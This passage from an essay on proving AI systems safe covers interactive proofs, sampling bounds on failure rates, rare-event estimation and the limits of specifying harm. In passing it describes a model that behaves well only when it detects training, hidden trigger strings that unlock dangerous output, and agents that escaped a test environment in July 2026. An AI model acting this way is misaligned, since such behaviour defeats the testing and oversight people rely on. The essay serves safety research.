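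The second exception is an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, at a random point, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, as the two lines did in the sum-check example. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to such a polynomial. However, the verifier needs the polynomial's values at points that are not database entries, and each of those values can depend on the whole database, so a trusted party would have to compute them. There is no known way to express human judgment as a low-degree polynomial.

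A universal safety claim falls outside the first exception. If people judge a million of a model's answers, the claim that none is harmful becomes false as soon as one judgment changes. A verifier who tolerates errors in 1% of the judgments could accept a model with 10,000 harmful answers. The claim that at most 5% of answers are harmful is more suitable, provided the true share is well below 5%. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust in this sense.

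*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies claims about such shares directly. To tell apart two shares that differ by *g*, an auditor normally has to evaluate about 1/*g*² outputs. With the model's owner as an untrusted prover, the auditor evaluates only about 1/*g* outputs and the owner evaluates the rest. For a difference of one percentage point, the auditor needs on the order of 100 evaluations instead of 10,000. But when the inputs come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 10,000 of them.

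The owner and the auditor may also grade the same output differently. The protocol still works if *g* is more than twice their average disagreement, so if they disagree on 2% of outputs, it can only settle differences above four percentage points. Disagreement at that rate would seriously limit claims about rare harms.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

In all these protocols, the verifier is a program that carries out each check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses the case where the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements, and rejects the schedule as soon as one fails.

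Each extra check makes a bad schedule less likely to pass, but it also gives a good schedule another chance to fail. Suppose there are 20 requirements, a bad schedule breaks one of them, and the organiser wrongly fails a good requirement 1% of the time. After 50 random checks, the bad schedule has less than an 8% chance of passing, but a good one has only about a 60% chance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that an interactive review can still meet fixed targets for both errors if somebody can bound how often each type of mistake occurs.

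Nobody has such bounds when the verifier is a language model. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions against challenges from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision. Of those, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, this advantage disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs of models.

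## Guarantees that allow a small probability of failure

Premise 5 is that nothing weaker than a proved universal claim counts as assurance. Other safety-critical fields accept weaker claims. Yao calls commercial aviation humanity's best safety-critical system and puts its reliability at about six nines, or roughly one failure in a million. That figure comes from flight records, not from an analysis of aircraft design. A developer can likewise look for a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds how often failures occur under a stated distribution of inputs, with a stated confidence. An interactive proof also has a small chance of error, but it supports a universal claim, whereas a probabilistic guarantee allows for some failures.

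### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs from some distribution, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from that distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *e*^(−*pn*). If *p* is larger than ln(1/δ)/*n*, that chance is below δ. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

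The confidence describes the test. A model whose failure rate exceeds the bound will pass less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 14 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 14 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra trials, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower always takes ten times as many trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method that also works when some trials fail. With no failures in *n* trials, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence. The constant is larger than the 3 in a one-sided bound because the method divides the 5% chance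 of error between an upper and a lower bound.

The number of trials needed is the same for the two-ReLU network as for a model with a trillion parameters, though each trial takes longer on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size. Hardness for coNP does not prevent sampling from bounding the failure rate, because this does not require determining whether a bad input exists. For example, a network might encode a formula with 300 variables that is false under exactly one assignment. Finding that assignment may be infeasible, but the failure rate on random assignments is 2⁻³⁰⁰, so a tester who reports "below 1 in 10,000" is correct.

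### Yao's claim about small error rates

Yao argues that verification stays intractable even if a small error rate is acceptable. The supporting theorem is that verification is coNP-complete for any tolerated error rate below the smallest nonzero rate a policy can have. In the construction from tautologies described earlier, an unsafe policy that reads *m* bits fails on at least one of its 2^*m* inputs, so its error rate is at least 2^(−*m*). Tolerating only rates below 2^(−*m*) is therefore equivalent to requiring that the policy never fail.

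Yao then says that a target of 10⁻⁹ "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Since 10⁻⁹ is about 2⁻³⁰, the theorem covers this target only for policies that read fewer than 30 bits. Such a policy has at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. More complex systems read more bits, so the theorem covers only smaller tolerances for them. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 332 bits, and at that size the theorem covers only tolerances below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

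As with other claims about proportions, it is still hard to determine exactly whether a model meets the target when its failure rate is extremely close to 10⁻⁹, but a sampling test does not have to get those cases right. It will often reject a model whose rate is just under the target, which inconveniences the developer but does not put anyone at risk.

In an appendix, Yao offers another theorem, meant to extend every impossibility result from perfect safety to any positive error rate. The proof has an inclusion backwards. It treats the policies with error at most ε as a subset of those with error at most δ, where δ < ε, but a stricter limit admits fewer policies. The theorem's conclusion, that the set of policies within any given error rate has zero volume, is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability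 below 1%.

The difficulty is the number of samples required. Yao describes a "death valley" between error rates above 0.01, which can be verified, and rates below 10⁻⁶, which high-stakes uses require. Three million trials are enough to verify a rate of 10⁻⁶, but the more a system is used, the lower its error rate must be. In one of Yao's examples, an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once per billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year.

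To keep the chance of any failure over *N* uses below 1%, the failure rate must be at most 0.01/*N*, and establishing that at 95% confidence takes 300*N* trials without a failure. The system in the example would need about 9.5 trillion trials to cover one year of use. A clean record in service gives only limited assurance, because *N* uses without a failure are still compatible with an average of three failures in the next *N*.

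### When the bound stops applying

The derivation requires test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose tests show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and 1% of the test prompts were in Spanish. All the failures could be on Spanish prompts, so if the developer then launches the model in Spain, the failure rate there could be as high as 1%. In general, if a change of use makes no input more than *k* times as likely as before, the failure rate rises by a factor of at most *k*. In this example, *k* is 100.

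An attacker makes *k* enormous. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions after one particular string of 20 random tokens. A tester who draws prompts at random will never see that string, and three billion trials without a failure will correctly show that the failure is rare on random prompts. But an attacker who knows the string can type it every time, and can publish it for others to use.

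Yao proves a related theorem about audits. For any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and causes a catastrophe on some other input. A tester can prevent a model from being fitted to the tests by drawing them at random after the model is finished. This restores the bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't remove the input that triggers the catastrophe. The tests also have to be new each time. If a developer retrains a model on the failures and then repeats the same tests, passing them proves very little.

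The model itself could also cause the mismatch. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Every test prompt then differs from real use in the feature that determines how the model behaves.

Searching for bad inputs is more useful against an attacker than sampling is, but it does not give a comparable bound. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to resist one search method usually transfers poorly to others, so an attacker may still succeed with a method the developer never tried.

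Premise 5 is therefore false for accidental failures in a stable setting, if the tolerable failure rate is no lower than about one in a million or one in a billion. The premise is much closer to true for deliberate misuse and hidden triggers, because the danger there comes from the worst input, while a sampling bound describes typical inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

Against one kind of attacker, sampling can support a claim about every nearby input. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard analysis of randomized smoothing, a method for image classifiers. The developer adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer.

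A small change to the original image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the old cloud overlaps the new one, so the share of copies that get a given label can't change much. If that share is at least *p* and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a total size below σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *p* = 0.99, that limit is 2.33σ. The method uses sampling only to estimate *p*, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

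The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so it does not contradict the hardness theorems. The sampling bound also limits the guarantee. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified distance at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Doubling that distance would take more than 10¹⁴ copies. Adding more noise also increases the distance, but makes the images harder to classify.

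Smoothing is still a standard technique. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) lists it among the main ways to certify single outputs. But its guarantee is local and has the same poor coverage as other local guarantees, so it does little to show that no prompt leads to dangerous output.

Tobler and colleagues also show why a 0.1% chance of an unlucky sample is seldom the main worry. They examined a certifier that uses bounds on a network's sensitivity instead of sampling. By rescaling the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, they made the certifier report that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. They then found successful attacks on 8,682 of the certified images, which the certifier had wrongly passed because of a programming bug.

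### Bounds that hold with certainty

Computing the failure rate exactly would remove the risk of an unlucky sample, but it means adding up the probability of every bad input. Marzari and colleagues proved that this calculation is #P-complete for neural networks with uniformly distributed inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) instead compute lower and upper bounds on the failure rate and tighten them step by step.

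For example, suppose the two-ReLU network's inputs are both uniformly random between 0 and 1, and an output above 0.6 counts as a failure. The verifier divides the input square into smaller squares and runs interval arithmetic on each. Some squares are certainly safe, some certainly fail, and the rest are undecided. The total area of the failing squares is a lower bound on the failure rate, and adding the area of the undecided squares gives an upper bound. The true failure rate is 16%.

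| Squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 64 | 9.4% | 31.3% |
| 256 | 11.7% | 21.9% |

A good verifier splits only the undecided squares. On a benchmark based on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. They also use it to prove fairness claims, for example that a network approves disadvantaged applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for others.

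These bounds are certain, but unlike sampling, they require a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for photographs or for the prompts people write. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of values in each input. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph just once gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Certificates for language models

Certification tools for language models mostly rely on sampling, and the guarantee depends on what they sample. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The user represents the possible prompts as a graph, and the program builds independent random prompts from parts of it. The certificate bounds the failure rate over that distribution. Specifying the distribution in a program makes the assumption about inputs explicit, so others can dispute it, but real users'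 prompts may still follow a different distribution.

The outputs also need a judge. Judging three billion outputs at one minute each would take one person about 5,700 years of nonstop work, so for rare failures the judge has to be a program. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a statistical method for certifying models with imperfect judges, using human-labelled examples to calibrate the judge. The certificate is relative to those examples, so any bias in their labels carries over to it. The paper warns against relying on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

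Nazeri and colleagues study a narrower quantity, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. If a first token has probability 0.001, the next has probability 0.2, and the text is then harmful whatever follows, the probability of harm is at least 0.0002. Their program searches for such sequences and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, even though the search relies on guesswork about the model's internal signals.

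In one test, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced only 12 complete answers, none of them harmful, which gave an upper bound of 26% on the probability of a harmful answer. The tree search found an unlikely token after which the model goes on to name the chemicals, which gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

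A lower bound on the probability of failure can show that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues still need sampling to show safety, and in this test the two bounds are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions, tested whether a program can estimate the probability of an output from too few samples to observe it. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and inputs made of independent random tokens. Each method had to estimate how often the model's top prediction is a particular token, using only 65,536 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

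One approach, importance sampling, makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only if three tokens each take a value with probability 1/1,000, so its probability is 10⁻⁹. If a program raises each of these probabilities to 1/2, the output appears in one run out of eight. Counting each appearance as 8 × 10⁻⁹ then gives the correct average of 10⁻⁹. However, it is hard to know which tokens to favour. If the search finds no input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero, just as it would be for a safe model.

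The other approach records the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs rather than searching for such an input. It splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the program counts how many would produce the output. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate, though both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because searching is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model computes a secure hash of its input, estimating the probability of a given hash is easy even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

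None of these estimates is a guarantee. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the 2024 comparison adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. They also found that recombining signals tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts are uncorrelated but not fully independent. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a 10% chance give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The new method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older method sometimes scored better because it tended to overestimate. The new method still depends on a fitted model of the internal signals, and all these experiments used the same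 kind of small transformer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a more ambitious plan, which is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from an explanation of the network's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. This estimate relies heavily on the conditions being independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

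The plan rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network is conjectured to have an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. This is compatible with the hardness theorems because it requires no more accuracy than sampling already achieves. The Alignment Research Center expects much better results for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the intended use, which is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low.

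A good enough estimator could also address hidden triggers. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. If every 20-token prompt has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ means that no such prompt fails. But proving that bound would also prove the universal claim, so it is just as hard in the worst case. An estimate that assumes independence without proving it avoids this hardness, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds.

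So far the results cover very simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide feedforward networks with random weights, before any training. The Center compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models. One has 432 parameters, less than a two-billionth as many as Kimi K2, and the Center says that merely matching sampling on it would be a "major research breakthrough".

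## Whether the missing specification is the tighter limit

The hardness theorems concern the computation needed to answer a verification query once someone has written it down. Suppose a machine could instantly and correctly decide whether any finite system meets any exact condition on its behaviour, over any set of allowed inputs. Premises 2, 3 and 4 of the argument from hardness would no longer matter, because a model with a trillion parameters would be as easy to verify as the two-ReLU network. But the machine would still need an exact condition, and nobody has one for many of the claims people most want to prove.

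### What a free machine could prove

| What people want | An exact condition the machine would accept | What a proof would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stable behaviour | Changing one token of a prompt never moves the probability of a refusal by more than 0.1 | The model steadily answers requests it should refuse |
| An agent that asks before deleting files | Every delete command follows a user's confirmation for the same file | The agent overwrites the file with zeros |
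| No dangerous recipes | The output never contains any of 10,000 listed strings | The recipe in other words or another language |
| No harm to people | None known | – |
| Honesty | None known | – |
| No help to an attacker | None known | – |

Nobody can prove any of the first three conditions for a frontier model today, so the machine would bring real gains. But each condition covers less than the developer wants, and adding to it closes only the loopholes that somebody has already found. A developer who learns about the overwriting trick can forbid overwriting too, but then somebody may think of moving the file to a folder that the system empties every night.

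The last three wishes are harder because they concern more than the text. An explanation of how a lock works helps a locksmith and a burglar equally, so a condition on the words alone cannot distinguish helping one from helping the other. A condition on the consequences could, but it would have to specify exactly who reads the explanation and what they do next.

### The case that specification fails first

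Andrew Dickson makes this case at length in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He responds to the architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues and to an earlier, bolder proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which described DNA synthesis machines that would not run, and drones that would not fly, without a proof of safety.

Dickson first objects that biology and society have no complete rules from which a proof could start. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a prover would have to derive its effect on a human body. According to Dickson, a leading simulation in 2022 followed one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to rule out by proof, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms would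 therefore need a model of everyone who might see its output.

Even with complete rules, a prover would need data on the initial conditions. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

The remaining difficulty is that a proof covers only a model of the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proofs covered bugs in the software, not whether the rover would land. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot tell whether a physical machine matches the one in the proof, and that a chatbot's user cannot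 tell which model is answering. The point about chatbots is weaker now, because interactive proofs can let a customer confirm that an answer came from an agreed model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, reaches a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof shows that the implementation meets the specification, but not that the specification captures those properties or that the real system behaves like the implementation. He argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model is accurate. He estimates that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

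Hatfield-Dodds sees an obstacle besides specification. He calls the weights of models with a few billion parameters "completely intractable to reason about", which is premise 3.

Part of Dickson's case is also about computation. A body with 36 trillion cells would not be too complex to analyse for a machine that could carry out any verification instantly. Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and such a machine could reason directly from that theory. It would still need a description of the body's physical state and a definition of harm. But a human body has roughly 10²⁸ atoms, and nobody can list their positions or define a healthy person in terms of how atoms are arranged. The missing data and definition of harm are therefore limits on specification, whereas the computation needed for simulation is not.

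### Claims narrow enough to write down

Omohundro's main reply is that engineers don't have to predict everything. They can design a system to be provably safe, and the proof can rest on a bound instead of a simulation. One of his examples is a weight on a spring. Its total energy never grows, so if the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the weight starts with at most 1 joule, it will never move more than 10 centimetres from the centre, whatever its exact starting position. A commenter doubted that complex neural networks obey any law this simple, and nobody has found one. The example still answers Dickson's demand for complete data, because a bound on the starting state can be enough.

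For DNA synthesis, Omohundro replaces the claim that a sequence is harmless with the claim that it carries a cryptographic signature from an authority that has approved it. The property to prove is that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, which can be stated exactly without any biology. The authority's experts must still judge whether a sequence is harmless, and the proof does not cover their judgment, which can be wrong. But the machine now refuses unfamiliar sequences by default, until somebody approves them.

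The drawback of the rule is the useful work it blocks. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 essay *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds set the exercise of specifying safety for a biology laboratory in a way that stops dangerous outcomes without stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics. A signature rule can pass this test only if the authority approves such work quickly and correctly.

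Tegmark and Omohundro's original programme depends less on a definition of harm than its critics suggest. They advise starting with goals that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". They also expect that the verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover the algorithms, turn them into ordinary code and write the proofs. This avoids most of the hardness of verifying networks and leaves specification as the main difficulty.

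Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to control is weaker. It uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. This is right for a finite system that the axioms describe completely. If the description leaves anything open, the lack of a proof shows only that some structure fitting the description violates the property, and the real system may not be that structure. The theorem also applies only to properties that someone has already stated in the language of the axioms.

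Omohundro also used the example of bridges. Engineers follow design rules that keep bridges standing for decades, and a program could prove that a new design obeys them. A critic answered that the rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

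Both camps use the rowhammer attack to support their position. A circuit diagram may imply that a program cannot change a protected memory cell, but in a real chip, rapidly accessing neighbouring cells can disturb the protected one electrically and change its contents. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the attack to illustrate why a real system may not behave as proved. The page rejects waiting for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, and calls such a proof probably impossible even in principle. Omohundro instead concludes that engineers should extend the formal model to the chip's electromagnetic behaviour and rewrite programs to avoid the dangerous access patterns. That would stop rowhammer, which is already known, but against a more capable adversary engineers would need to add the missing physics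 before anyone had found the attack that exploits it.

A bet about a lock tests this approach on a simple physical case. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that this project would fail. To win, Goldhaber needs a verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026, and expert attempts to pick the lock must then fail by the end of 2027. He later put his chances below 10% because he had expected a relevant project to start within six months and none had.

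The terms of the bet immediately raised the problem of specification. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Another argued that any definition would have unanticipated gaps, and that an arbiter should judge whether it was adequate. Omohundro's preferred design would make the definition matter less, because the part of the lock that an attacker can reach would contain no information about the correct key. The proof would not need a list of picking tools, but it would still need a correct account of what the attacker can reach.

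### Drafts by AI, review by people

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. Goldhaber and Omohundro add libraries of reusable specifications and automated adversaries that look for gaps. AI could help a great deal here, because a model can translate a page of English into formal conditions, list cases the page doesn't cover, and show a person examples of what each version of the specification would allow.

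The free machine would also help developers find mistakes in a specification. For the faulty specification that accepted 0 as the largest number in any list, a developer could ask the machine for a result that meets the condition but does not appear in the list, and the answer would expose the mistake. This works because anyone can recognise a wrong maximum. When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, or cannot tell, more examples do not settle what the specification should be.

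Recent work treats review as the bottleneck. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Because a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem's statement, the paper recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them with large numbers of generated inputs. An October 2025 post, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, makes the same point as Hatfield-Dodds about the gap between the specification and the world, but still favors using proofs to harden basic internet software.

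The advocates have moved towards claims of that kind. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that shares its title with the 2024 essay, describes using AI to write verified code and applying this to the messaging app Signal. He also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, a larger share of their knowledge can be extracted as code. If so, verified software could replace more of what networks do. Hatfield-Dodds, however, expects that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Neither has strong evidence yet. Even if Tegmark is right, the extracted code needs a specification, which would still be difficult to write for a system that gives medical or political advice.

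### A second network as the specification

A developer who cannot define harm can train a network, called a judge, to recognise it. The judge reads a prompt and the model's answer and returns a harm score from 0 to 1. The claim "for every prompt of up to 20 tokens, the judge scores the model's answer below 0.5" is exact, so a verifier with unlimited computing power could check whether it is true.

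The judge's false positives and false negatives would both carry over to the proof. Suppose the model is harmless, but the judge wrongly flags its answers to one prompt in a billion. With about 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts, about 10⁹¹ count as counterexamples, so the machine returns "violated" and a harmless counterexample. The developer can raise the threshold to 0.9, but then the judge misses more harmful answers.

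Missed harms are the greater danger. A developer who only wants to bound a failure rate can correct for the share of failures that the judge misses, but one who wants to prove a universal claim cannot, because "the judge never flags an answer" can be true however many harmful answers the judge misses. If the developer retrains the model until the proof succeeds, training may remove the harm or shift it to kinds of answers the judge misses, and the proof would succeed in either case.

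Verifying the judge separately would not help, because showing that it is right about every text requires the definition of harm that the developer lacks. The free machine could search for texts on which two judges disagree, and people could label those texts and retrain the judges. This would probably make the judges much better, but it would quickly take up people's time, since there could be more disagreements than anyone can read.

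Without a free machine, a learned specification also makes the query larger. With 20 undecided ReLUs in each network, the number of cases can rise from about a million for one network to about a trillion for both together. In practice the judge would have far more than 20, because it has to handle every text the model might write. The complexity class stays the same if texts are short, since Feng and Stiller's result on leaks needs only a judge that runs in polynomial time. A small judge would keep the query manageable, but it would probably be easier to fool.

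### Richer specifications make harder queries

Other definitions of harm do raise the complexity class. Under one definition, an answer gives "no help to an attacker" if, for every plan the attacker could carry out after reading it, there exists an equally good plan the attacker could have found without it. This alternates "for all" and "there exists", so checking it can be harder than a problem in coNP. If the definition compares exact probabilities of success, checking it involves counting. If it covers all the consequences in a world model with a fixed memory, however long they last, the problem can rise to PSPACE.

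An efficient algorithm for ordinary verification queries, which are coNP-complete, would also handle queries with a fixed number of quantifier alternations, because it could solve one query as a step in solving another. Nobody knows whether it would extend to exact counting or to very long runs.

Narrowing a claim often eases both problems at once. The signature rule for DNA is easy to state, and the proof concerns a short piece of code that checks signatures. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of two papers for a 2026 conference, describes a similar division in alignment theory. One paper proves lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment that hold even in the best case. The other formalizes corrigibility, roughly whether a system accepts correction and shutdown, as one of the narrow targets that remain tractable.

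### Which limit binds first

For broad harms, the missing specification is likely the tighter limit. Even a verifier with no computational limits could not prove that a chatbot never harms anyone, because the developer would have no exact definition of harm for it to check.

The opposite thought experiment supports the view that computation is the tighter limit. Suppose the developer had a perfect formal definition of harm, including an accurate world model, but verification still took as much computation as it does now. The developer still could not prove that a frontier model meets the definition, since nobody can prove even much simpler claims about such a model. For broad harms, then, either limit is enough to prevent a proof.

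Solving the specification problem would help more than solving the verification problem, however. Even without any proof about the model, developers could use a perfect definition of harm to score tests, train models and monitor them in use, and they could demand proofs about individual outputs. Without that definition, a verifier with unlimited computing power could prove only the narrow claims that somebody had managed to write down. Specification is therefore the tighter limit for broad harms, and if nobody ever proves a chatbot harmless, the hardness theorems will not be the main reason.

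When a claim is already exact, the difficulty of proving it is the tighter limit. "No pixel change of up to 2/255 alters this label" has been a precise claim for years, but verifiers still fail on large networks. The same would be true of many claims about a language model's internal stability. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, one commenter predicted that interval bounds on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would be too loose to mean anything. Omohundro conceded that bounding the behaviour of transformers may not be fruitful and preferred to demand proofs about the programs they write. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

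Both limits are less severe for some useful security claims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several, among them that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated and that outgoing data stays within a set limit. Engineers can state these claims exactly and prove them about the software around the model, without analysing its weights. The proofs would not show that the model is harmless, and they would still depend on the hardware behaving as assumed. But agents like those that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 would have fewer software flaws to exploit, whatever their aims.
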